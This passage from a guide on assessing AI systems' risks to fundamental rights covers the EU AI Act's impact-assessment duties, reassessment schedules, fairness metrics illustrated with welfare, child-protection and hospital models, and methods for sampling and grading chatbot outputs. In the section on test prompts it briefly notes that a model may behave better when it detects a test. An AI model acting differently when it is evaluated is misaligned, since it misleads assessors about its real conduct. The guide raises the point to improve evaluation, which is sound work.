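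The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This saves work, but the earlier assessment can be a poor fit when two cities use the same model for very different populations. The deployer should at least redo the parts on affected groups and risks.

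The list does not require deployers to compare the system with less intrusive options, set limits on acceptable harm or consult anyone. Recital 96 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, says only that deployers "could" consult representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. A deployer can therefore comply with Article 27 and still produce what ECNL would call a weak FRIA. ECNL's signs of weakness include token consultation, vague measures such as staff training, and a text that reads like a justification for a decision already made.

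The duty to update is also weak. A deployer must update the information if it "considers" that something on the list has changed. There is no fixed interval, so a deployer that never looks for changes may never have to update the information.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the FRIA relates to the data protection assessment. Previously the FRIA had to complement that assessment. Now a deployer may refer to, or copy in, the parts of it that already meet a requirement of Article 27. This avoids duplication, but it may encourage deployers to treat the FRIA as a privacy matter. A data protection assessment of the advances model might cover why DWP needs each detail of a claim but omit the fact that older applicants face more checks, a risk the deployer would still have to analyse.

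The same regulation could make the analysis easier. It extends to deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. This removes one common excuse for leaving a group untested. The use must be strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, so an owner should first check whether less sensitive data would be enough.

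Article 27 applies from 2 December 2027. The new rules generally apply to a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly after that date, so a bank could keep using an unchanged credit model from 2026 without ever completing a FRIA. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change. The regulation gives no guidance on how a deployer can assess a system "prior to deploying" it when it has been running for years. The practical solution is to assess the system as it is now, using evidence from live use, rather than reconstruct what someone might have predicted before launch.

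On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27, with a notice explaining who must complete it and when. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final questionnaire, which will also be available online, to notify the authority. The draft may still change, so an owner that starts now should organise its notes under the six headings of Article 27.

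### Fixed dates and triggers

The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, offers a more specific schedule for AI in criminal justice, as guidance rather than law. The assessment framework in its *Appendix H* recommends reassessing substantial-risk systems every year, and immediately after any of five kinds of event. Owners of other systems can adapt these triggers, provided they also decide how they will find out about each event.

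| Trigger | Example for the advances model | How the owner would find out |
|---|---|---|
| System change | A retrained version is ready to go live | Engineers cannot release it until the assessment lead has replied |
| New use or population | Another team wants the scores for its own checks | Staff must request permission for any new use |
| Performance problem | Staff confirm fraud in a falling share of referrals | A monthly report compares the share with a fixed limit |
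| Rights concern | A food bank reports that delayed claimants are going hungry | Complaints staff pass on every such report within a week |
| Change of law or surroundings | Parliament changes who can get an advance | A named lawyer checks for changes each quarter |

An assessment on a fixed date happens even when nobody has noticed a problem, so it protects better than a trigger against slow changes and harms that victims can't recognise. But it can come late. If a harm is equally likely to begin at any time, it will have lasted half the interval on average when the next assessment starts. A fault that delays 50 people a week without good reason would affect about 1,300 people on average before a yearly assessment (50 × 26 weeks), and about 325 before a quarterly one. The owner can choose the interval by first deciding how many people it could accept harming before it found out.

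Triggers allow a faster response, but only to events that someone recognises and reports. They also tempt people to label an event so that it doesn't count as a trigger. An engineer who knows that a "change to the decision logic" means weeks of extra work may call the change maintenance. Retraining is a typical borderline case, because the code stays the same.

An owner therefore needs both, but not every change needs a full assessment. Every new version can go through a short standard test that compares its results for each group with those of the version it replaces. A full assessment follows if the results cross a limit, or if the system is used for a new purpose or population. If every update required a full assessment, the owner of a chatbot built on a rented model might face one every few weeks, and would probably stop doing them. The owner also needs a contract that requires the vendor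 to give notice of updates. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends negotiating this with vendors, along with access to data.

That schedule has the vendor return to conduct the new assessment, but the owner should lead it instead, using the vendor's technical results. Although the vendor knows the system best, it has a commercial reason to find no problems.

Canada makes scheduled review a legal requirement for its federal government. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. As amended in 2023, the directive also requires departments to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Departments choose the interval, but one that has never done a review has clearly broken the rule. To establish a breach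 of Article 27, by contrast, an authority would have to show that the deployer knew or should have known of a change. The Treasury Board, which issues the directive, has revised it several times, so departments should check these details against the latest text.

### Who does the work and who signs

HUDERIA recommends a team of technical and non-technical members, and lists human rights, data protection, data science, security and testing as examples of useful expertise. For a benefits model, the team should also include someone who handles claims and knows how staff really use the scores. An owner that bought its system needs a contact at the provider who must answer questions by a deadline. A small council might cover all this with three people and a few days of outside legal advice.

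The conclusions a team is allowed to reach matter as much as who is on it. In ECNL's module, Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute for Human Rights looks for senior responsibility, a team that has human rights skills and is allowed to advise against using the system, and real engagement with affected people. Without that permission, the team can only suggest improvements to a decision managers have already made.

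The person who signs should have the power to stop the system and shouldn't manage the project. At DWP that could be a director general. The head of the fraud programme would be a poor choice because the programme's success depends partly on the model. The 2023 version of the Canadian directive requires more senior approval for systems with greater impact. Systems at the third impact level need approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and those at the fourth need approval from the Treasury Board. An owner elsewhere could do the same so that senior managers don't spend time on trivial systems.

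A second person should check the assessment before anyone signs it. Mantelero's advice for EU-funded research includes separate questionnaires for the researchers who assess a project and for its reviewers. The reviewer's most useful task is to look for what is missing, such as a group that nobody consulted or a measure without a deadline.

The record should let a stranger reconstruct what the team knew and why the owner acted as it did. At a minimum it needs:

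- the version of the system, the dates and the data that the team examined;
- the indicators and limits, with the date on which the owner fixed them;
- whom the team consulted, what they said, and what changed as a result;
- all the results, including those that raised no concern;
- the decision, the reasons for it, and any disagreement within the team;
- each measure, with a responsible person and a deadline;
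- the date of the next assessment.

Owners are more likely to leave out disagreements than any other item, because a disagreement on file looks bad if something later goes wrong. Disagreements are also the most useful item for the next team, which can check who was right.

Outsiders will read some of this documentation. According to ECNL, public authorities must publish a summary of their FRIA in an EU database, but banks and insurers need not. Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a non-public part of the database. Under the European Union's amended rules, bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which can obtain them from the provider or deployer. An owner that keeps personal data and security details in a separate annex can publish the rest without heavy redaction.

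### Why thresholds come before results

A threshold is a figure or event that commits the owner to a particular action. An owner who sets the threshold after seeing the results can almost always find a version of the test that the system passes. The owner could compare older applicants with the average applicant instead of with younger ones, leave out a bad month, or decide that a ratio of 2.8 is acceptable because the delays are short. Each choice might be defensible and made honestly, but the people making it would know which option avoids expensive work. Readers can't judge DWP's phrase "minimal concerns" without knowing what result the department would have considered serious.

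Choosing the tests in advance also guards against false alarms. Suppose a model treats everyone equally and an assessor makes 20 independent comparisons between groups, each with a 5% risk of showing a difference by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An owner that has seen many false alarms will find it easy to dismiss a real problem. The team should therefore name the few comparisons that will decide the outcome and treat the rest as leads for further work.

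For a model like DWP's, an owner might set two limits. If the model refers any group more than 1.5 times as often as the comparison group, and staff don't confirm fraud in a larger share of that group's referrals, the team must explain the gap within a month. If the ratio is above 2, staff stop using the scores and check requests at random until someone has fixed the problem. DWP's figures for applicants aged 55 to 65 would cross the second limit. These numbers are examples, and a harm worse than a short delay would call for stricter ones. For violations of absolute rights, the limit should be a single confirmed case.

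Small groups need a separate rule because chance affects their results more. If a model refers 8 of 100 applicants in one group and 400 of 10,000 in another, the ratio of the referral rates is 2, but allowing for chance, the true ratio could be from about 1 to about 4. The owner can decide beforehand to combine several months of data, or to have someone read every referred case from the small group. Otherwise the owner will keep concluding that there are too few cases to tell, even though these are the groups they know least about.

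With fixed thresholds, staff may treat anything below the limit as approved. But if a system refers one group 1.4 times as often as others every year, that difference needs a reason even when it is below the limit. The written rule should say that the person who signs may always act before a threshold is reached, but may not delay once it is. If a threshold proves badly chosen, the owner can change it for the next assessment and record why, but the old one still applies to results already in hand. It helps to leave a dated copy of the rule with someone outside the team, such as the internal auditor.

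### A calendar for one year

Suppose an EU benefits agency plans to start using a model like DWP's in January 2028, a month after Article 27 begins to apply. Its first year might look like this:

| When | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2027 | The team answers the zero questions, meets claimants and welfare advisers, completes the FRIA and fixes the thresholds | Assessment lead |
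| December 2027 | The director decides whether to go ahead, signs, notifies the authority and publishes the summary | Director |
| January 2028 | The model goes live, and staff begin to record delays and outcomes for each group | Head of claims |
| February | The team compares the first month's figures with the forecasts in the FRIA | Data analyst |
| April and July | Quarterly check of referrals, delays and complaints against the thresholds | Data analyst |
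| June | Second meeting with claimants, advisers and the staff who act on the scores | Assessment lead |
| September | The team reviews the thresholds for the annual assessment before anyone extracts the data | Assessment lead |
| October and November | Full reassessment, including the zero questions, followed by a check by the reviewer | Assessment lead, then reviewer |
| December | The director decides whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the model, and the agency updates the FRIA and its summary | Director |
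| Any time | A trigger starts a short test or a full assessment, under the rules fixed in 2027 | Whoever learns of the event |

The February check matters because forecasts are most likely to prove wrong in a new system's first weeks, when few people depend on it yet. The September review comes early so that the agency can choose its limits before it knows whom they affect. By October it will know, because the analyst will have seen the numbers.

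## Checking decisions and outputs for harm to rights

To check a system that scores people, an analyst compares its predictions with what turned out to be true. Each person falls into one of four groups: those the system flagged correctly (true positives, TP), those it flagged wrongly (false positives, FP), those it should have flagged but missed (false negatives, FN) and those it was right not to flag (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

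| Measure | Formula | Meaning for a fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | Share of all applicants who commit fraud |
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of fraudulent applicants whom the model flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of honest applicants whom the model flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged applicants who did commit fraud |
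| Disparity ratio | One group's rate / comparison group's rate | How many times as often something happens to one group |

Precision is the easiest to calculate, because it requires outcomes only for flagged people, whom staff have already checked. The detection rate and the false positive rate also require outcomes for the people the model didn't flag. Staff can get these by reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases, as they do with low-risk requests at DWP. Without such a sample, an owner doesn't know how many cases its model misses.

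### A high score for a rare event

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a child-welfare model that the authors' organisation, Eticas, audited in a Latin American country in 2019 and 2020. The paper doesn't name the country because the client never released the audit. The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. It draws on 280 variables from seven administrative sources and covers 3.9 million children. Each month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children who score highest.

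The model's quality was reported as an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.94. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was separated than to a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. But caseworkers see alerts rather than the whole ranking. At the alert threshold, the model detected 73% of the children who were separated, so it missed about one in four.

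Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report the precision, so the counts below are rough estimates based on their figures, not results of the audit.

| Per 1,000 children | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | about 2 | about 48 | 50 |
| No alert | about 1 | about 949 | 950 |
| Total | 3 | 997 | 1,000 |

Precision is therefore about 4% (3 × 0.73 / 50), which means about one alert in 23 is correct. That is much better than chance, since 50 children picked at random would include a separated child about one time in seven. But a caseworker who hears "0.94" will probably expect most alerts to be right.

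AUC takes no account of how rare an event is, which is a more exact criticism than Galdon Clavell and Magaard's claim that rarity inflates it. If 300 children in 1,000 were separated, and the detection rate and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 87% and the AUC could still be 0.94. Plain accuracy is even less informative here, because a model that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.7% of the children. An owner should therefore report the detection rate and the precision at the threshold staff use.

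The harm from the 48 wrong alerts depends on what follows them. If an alert leads to an offer of childcare or counselling, a wrong one does the family little harm. If it leads to an unannounced inspection, 48 families in every 1,000 undergo one because of a wrong prediction, which may interfere with their right to private and family life.

### What the model was really predicting

Even these figures are meaningful only if separation from the family is the right thing to predict. The ministry described the system as a way to find children whose rights are at risk. The developers had tested five measurable substitutes for that risk and chosen separation because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe abuse or neglect and are never separated, because the programmes are full, a judge decides otherwise, or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore directs staff to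 children who resemble the agency's past cases.

Some of the 48 "false" alerts may therefore concern children in real danger whom the agency never reached, and some of the "correct" ones may concern families that officials should not have separated. Recalculating from the same records can't show how many. To find out, the owner would need experienced social workers who don't know what the model predicted to assess a random sample of children, some with alerts and some without.

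The auditors also compared how often the model rated different groups as high risk. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction as other children. Risk scores rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell, which supports Eticas's earlier fear that the model would work as a poverty detector. The model used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers.

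Citizens got high-risk predictions 1.62 times as often as foreign children. An alert is supposed to bring help, so the lower rate for foreign children may mean that the system misses them. Migrant children were probably underrepresented in the data because many have no national identity number. In a fraud model, the same ratio would look like a disadvantage for citizens. An analyst therefore has to decide whether it is better or worse to be flagged before interpreting any disparity ratio.

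The developers also excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information on their parents, from training and testing, but the live system still scored them. The error rates from testing therefore don't apply to these children. An assessor can check for this problem in an afternoon by listing the groups the system scores and looking for each one in the test data.

### Why removing an attribute doesn't remove the disparity

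The developers deliberately kept Indigenous status out of the child-welfare model. Indigenous children still received higher predicted risk than other children, at a ratio of 1.0 to 0.78. Other variables, such as municipality, household income or a family's history with the agency, can carry much of the same information. The gap alone doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong, since Indigenous children may face more hardship. But leaving the attribute out meant that nobody could monitor the gap using the model's own variables.

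An investigation in Rotterdam used two tests that help to separate these effects. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city ranked welfare recipients with a fraud model that used 315 variables, and referred the top 10% for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model, its code and its training data. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data, labelled everyone in one copy a man and everyone in the other a woman, and scored both. The first test shows whether the model flags women more often, and the second shows whether the gender variable itself is the reason.

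An owner who runs only the second test can miss a serious problem. In the child-welfare model, changing a child's Indigenous status would not have changed the output, because the model didn't use it. The Rotterdam model had no variable for ethnicity but had several for language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on grounds of origin.

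Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of investigations for each group on privacy grounds, so Lighthouse Reports could not compare error rates. It could show who was more likely to come under suspicion, but not how often the suspicion was justified. The city's own code included a script to check whether the high-risk group contained too many people of one gender, age or district, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

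### When groups have different base rates

Suppose an owner wants its model to have the same precision, the same detection rate and the same false positive rate for every group. If the groups' base rates differ, this is impossible unless the model makes no mistakes. The reason lies in how the measures depend on each other. With p for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate:

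precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

If D and F are the same for two groups, the group with the lower p has fewer true cases and more people who could be flagged wrongly, so its precision is lower. Rearranging the formula gives a result that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × D

If precision and the true positive rate are equal across two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that a system can't equalize all three measures across such groups, so someone has to choose among them.

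The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is correct.

Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. The auditors had 2,874 records from one hospital, and the system predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) gives counts for younger adults that are small enough to check by hand.

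| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 143 | 217 |
| Deaths | 20 (14.0%) | 12 (5.5%) |
| Alerts | 28 | 28 |
| Correct alerts | 19 | 11 |
| Precision | 67.9% | 39.3% |
| False positive rate | 9 of 123 (7.3%) | 17 of 205 (8.3%) |
| Detection rate | 19 of 20 (95.0%) | 11 of 12 (91.7%) |

Most of the gap in precision, which looks like clear evidence of bias against women, comes from the difference in base rates. The detection and false positive rates, calculated from the same counts, are similar for women and men. Even if both rates had been exactly the same for women as for men, precision for women would still have been only about 43%, because far fewer of them died.

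The audit used a tolerance band of 0.8 to 1.25 for disparity ratios. The lower limit resembles the "four-fifths rule" in American guidelines on hiring, and the upper limit is its inverse. With men aged 60 and over as the comparison group, the precision ratio was 1.35 for younger men and 0.78 for younger women, both outside the band. Compared with younger men, younger women had a ratio of 0.58. Because the ratio depends on the comparison group, an owner should fix that group in advance, along with the thresholds.

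The auditors concluded that the system tends to underestimate risk for women aged 18 to 39, and advised warning hospital staff. The data support this only weakly. Low precision means too many alerts, which is the opposite of underestimating risk. The false negative rate (the share of deaths the system missed) is relevant, and its ratio for younger women was 1.43, but that figure is based on one missed death among 12. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 38%. Combining everyone under 60 gives 5 missed deaths among 64 women and 3 among 80 men, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. By then the system had processed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 centres, so the question could have been answered with a larger sample.

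The low precision could still harm younger women in another way, because nurses who learn that most alerts about these patients are wrong may respond more slowly to the ones that are right. The data can also overstate the number of false alerts, since a patient who survives thanks to an alert counts as a false positive. This can happen with any system whose warnings change outcomes, so staff should review a sample of "false" alerts before anyone tries to reduce them.

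### Which measure should decide

Making groups equal on one measure usually makes them less equal on another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold, the first group has the higher false positive rate. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to the same level, 26.9%, but it does so by wrongly flagging more people in the second group, and nobody in the first group is better off.

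That example supports the argument in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness. Different base rates alone can make those rates unequal, even if the model treats individuals the same way. But unfair treatment may have shaped the base rates in the records. If investigators have always checked one neighbourhood more closely, they will have found more fraud there, and a model can reproduce that pattern while being equally precise for every neighbourhood. The mathematics shows that an owner must choose between measures of fairness, but it doesn't show that the recorded base rates are accurate.

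The choice of measure should depend on which mistake does more harm to the person affected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. Calibration means that a given score, such as 20%, corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. For DWP's model, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because a false positive delays an honest applicant. For the child-welfare model, the detection rate would deserve the most weight if alerts bring help. In either case, the owner should publish the other measures too, so that people who disagree with the choice can see its drawbacks.

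### Sampling what a generative system produces

A chatbot or image generator has no list of flagged people to check, so the assessor has to collect outputs from real use or test prompts. The assessor then decides which outputs harm someone's rights and estimates how often that happens.

Logs of real conversations show what people ask and how the system answers. The owner should sample them at random, because the examples that staff remember or users complain about can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs. Even a random sample leaves out people who gave up on the system, and much of it may come from a few heavy users. An answer can also look harmless without the rest of the conversation, such as general advice on fasting given to someone who has just described an eating disorder. Conversations contain personal data, so the owner should remove names and other identifying details and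 limit who reads them.

A system can produce many harmful outputs even if reviewers find none in a random sample. If they read 300 random outputs and find no harm, the true rate could still be just under 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, since a rate of 1% would give a sample with no harmful outputs about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). For a service that gives 100,000 answers a day, that would be almost 1,000 harmful answers daily. After n outputs with no harm found, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/n, though this approximation doesn't work for very small samples.

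| Outputs read, none harmful | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row matters because of minority languages. If 2% of a chatbot's outputs are in one language, a random sample of 300 will include about 6 in that language. All 6 could be fine even if more than a third of the answers in that language were harmful. Reviewers would have to read about 15,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 300 in that language.

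The owner should draw a stratified sample. This means dividing the traffic into groups, or strata, and drawing enough outputs from each to measure its rate of harm, for instance 300 per language. To estimate the overall rate, the owner multiplies each group's rate by its share of traffic and adds the results. Suppose 98% of answers are in the main language and 2% in a minority language, and harm occurs in 0.5% of the first and 10% of the second. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.7%, which looks reassuring although the rate in the minority language is 20 times that in the main one. The owner should therefore report each group separately. It can also stratify by topic, so that it checks enough questions about asylum or suicide even if far more users ask for recipes.

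This method is impractical for very rare but severe harms. Nobody is likely to read 30,000 outputs to show that a chatbot reveals someone's home address less than once in 10,000 answers. Test prompts are more efficient for such cases.

### Test prompts and the people or programs that grade them

Assessors can use test prompts to create situations that seldom occur in a sample. Pairs of prompts that differ in one detail are especially useful for detecting discrimination. An assessor might ask a chatbot the same question about a rent dispute many times, changing only the tenant's name, and compare how often it mentions the right to appeal. This resembles the Rotterdam test with two copies of the data and has the same weakness, because real tenants from different groups also differ in dialect, what they know and what they think to ask.

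The results show how the system behaves on those prompts, but the rate in real use may be quite different. Experts tend to write clearer questions than worried users do, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. If an assessor produces 300 outputs from 10 scenarios, the answers within each scenario will resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 300 independent outputs would, and the 1% limit in the table above no longer holds. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that most test sets are in English and a few other widely used languages. A system can therefore pass all of its auditor's tests and still fail people who use it in another language.

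The assessor then needs a way to grade the sampled outputs. Human reviewers are slow and miss insults in dialects they don't know. Keyword rules are fast but ignore context. Language models can read context, but they may share the blind spots of the system they grade, particularly if both come from the same provider. In every case the assessor should have people independently label a random part of the sample, measure how often they agree, and compare any automatic grades with their labels.

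Grader errors matter most when harm is rare, for the same reason as in the child-welfare model. Imagine a grader that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the others. The apparent rate of harm is almost 6%, and only about 15% of the flagged outputs deserve it. An assessor who knows the grader's detection rate D and false positive rate F can correct the total:

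true rate = (flagged share − F) / (D − F) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

The correction works only if D and F are accurate for the outputs being graded. A grader that often mistakes slang for abuse will make a chatbot seem to treat people who use that slang worse than it does, so the assessor should measure the grader's errors separately for each language or dialect.

### From outputs to a judgement about rights

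The main study by Raman and colleagues tested a general method for assessing one model's risks to human rights. Assessors first choose a use of the model and the tasks within that use that could affect rights most. They then design measures of harmful behaviour. Finally, they rate the risk to each right by its scale, its scope, its likelihood and how far someone could remedy the harm. The last factor has no measure of its own because it depends on the organisation using the model.

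For the headlines, the researchers varied the instructions in 12 ways, such as asking for a "factual" headline or one in the style of the Associated Press. Besides counting uncorrected falsehoods, they placed each headline on a political scale and compared it with the original. The models significantly strengthened the original's political slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash strengthened it most often (5.76%) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 least often (0.48%), although Claude also reversed it most often (0.83%). All five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did.

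The study handled grading more openly than most owners do. Two of the researchers labelled 120 generated headlines and the 14 originals by hand, and their agreement was strong (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The keyword program that labelled the rest found 81% of the features the researchers marked, and 77% of the features it reported were correct. But agreement on a label doesn't make it a good measure of harm. One example of a headline that failed to correct the claim reported that Trump's "Eating the Dogs" remark had lowered his approval in a focus group, which readers would be unlikely to take as confirmation that anyone ate a dog.

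The last stage is the weakest because no rule links the percentages to the ratings. Raman and colleagues found that 18.5% of headlines left the falsehood uncorrected, and rated the likelihood of harm to access to information as medium. They rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, although changes of slant were far rarer. The frequent mentions of ethnicity may explain the higher rating, but another team could use the same data and rank the two harms in the opposite order. An owner that adopts the method should define low, medium and high beforehand.

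The narrow focus is useful to an owner. A newsroom needs to know how the model handles false claims about minorities in its own headlines, not whether the model is safe for human rights in general, and it can repeat this test with its own articles in a few days. The results provide little evidence about medical or legal uses, as the researchers acknowledge, and all 14 articles were in English and covered a single event.

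### Getting the sensitive data that tests need

Testing for discrimination against a group requires knowing who belongs to it. Privacy law restricts this data, with good reason, because lists of people by religion or ethnicity have been used to persecute them. So owners test only for the characteristics they already have data on. The Robot Laura audit covered only sex and age, and age was the only protected characteristic DWP could measure.

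EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These are data about a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, genes, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Age, sex and nationality aren't on the list, so an owner can test for disparities in them under the ordinary rules and shouldn't cite the special-category rules as a reason not to.

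For the special categories, the current rule is Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026 to replace a narrower provision for providers of high-risk systems. The new rule still covers those providers and, besides the deployers of high-risk systems mentioned earlier, adds providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The use must still be strictly necessary, and for the newcomers the possible bias must be one that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. All six of these conditions apply:

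- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the owner applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gets access to it;
- the owner deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
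- the owner's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this strictness. National Law Review reported that their joint opinion of January 2026 recommended keeping the strict necessity test, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, the rule only gives permission and explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias. A deployer can therefore still choose not to check for it, unless another law requires a check.

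Two of the conditions make repeated assessment harder. The ban on access by other parties complicates an independent audit. A cautious owner can run the auditor's code on its own computers and hand over only totals for each group, leaving out groups so small that the totals would identify someone. Because of the duty to delete, last year's individual data may be gone when the next assessment begins. The owner should therefore test the corrected system before it declares the bias corrected, and keep the group totals for later comparison.

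If an owner can't collect the data, it may have to guess group membership from names or neighbourhoods. The guess can reveal sensitive information, so it needs the same legal check. Guessing also tends to make disparities look smaller. Suppose a model flags 20% of one group and 10% of another, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that a fifth of the people the owner assigns to each group really belong to the other. If those errors are unrelated to the model's scores, the owner will measure rates of 18% and 12%, a ratio of 1.5. The measured ratio may then fall inside the tolerance band when the true ratio is outside it.

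## Checking outputs for cultural fit

Whether a lesson plan or a letter of condolence suits the people who receive it depends on what they know, how they speak and what they value, and they may disagree with each other. Staff can't check this against a later outcome, the way they can check a model's prediction of fraud. The assessor also has to know what kind of failure to look for, because a method that finds one kind can miss another completely.

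### Four kinds of failure

A system can get facts about a culture wrong, reduce the culture to a stereotype, break a norm such as a form of address or a taboo, or impose outside values. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all four from Hawaiʻi, where public schools have to teach Hawaiian language and culture.

| Failure | Example output | Why it is easy to miss |
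|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | A summary of traditional stories for a class mixes up two tales about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about catching the sun | It reads well to anyone who doesn't know the stories |
| Stereotype | A maths puzzle for ten-year-olds in Honolulu is about picking pineapples | One such puzzle looks harmless |
| Breach of a norm | A letter in Hawaiian uses phrases that people would never put in a letter | The grammar may be correct |
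| Outside values | An answer about Captain James Cook says that people welcomed him, that tensions grew and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death | Every statement in it is true |

The answer about Cook fails because it leaves out that he tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. A fact-checker would pass the answer, and so would most readers outside Hawaiʻi. The pineapple puzzle doesn't contain a false statement either. But pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, and teachers said AI tools keep mentioning the fruit. They would have preferred taro, which means more to their pupils.

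Breaking a taboo can do more harm than using an odd phrase. Some Aboriginal Australian families avoid using the name of a relative who has recently died, so a condolence letter that repeats the name could hurt them.

### Placing a model on a map of values

Research on outside values has relied heavily on surveys. The World Values Survey has recorded people's beliefs in countries around the world since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed a map of countries based on ten survey questions about topics such as God, abortion, national pride and trust in other people. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and protection of the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

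Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed language models on this map. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the method with models that anyone can download. It works like this:

1. Put people's answers to the ten questions on a common scale, so that a question with ten possible answers doesn't count for more than one with two.
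2. Find the two combinations of questions that account for most of the differences between people (principal component analysis), and rotate them so that each question belongs mainly to one axis.
3. Average the people in each country, using weights that correct for uneven sampling. This gives each country a point on the map.
4. Put the same ten questions to the model, and convert its answers in the same way.
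5. Measure the straight-line distance from the model to each country: d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

Tao and colleagues told five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer as an average human being, and compared their answers with those of 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Telling it to answer as someone from Jordan reduced its distance from Jordan to 0.36, but the same instruction for Finland increased its distance from Finland to 2.43. A model's position therefore depends on its instructions, so an owner who tests a model without the instructions it has in live use may get results that do not reflect what users see.

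The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026, *GYROval*), so two models at the same point can still disagree on individual questions.

### How much of a position is noise

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models, the same 10 questions and the 88 countries that had complete data. They wanted to know whether a model's answer says anything stable about the model, since it can also vary by chance or with the wording of the prompt. For each model m and question q they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

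NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

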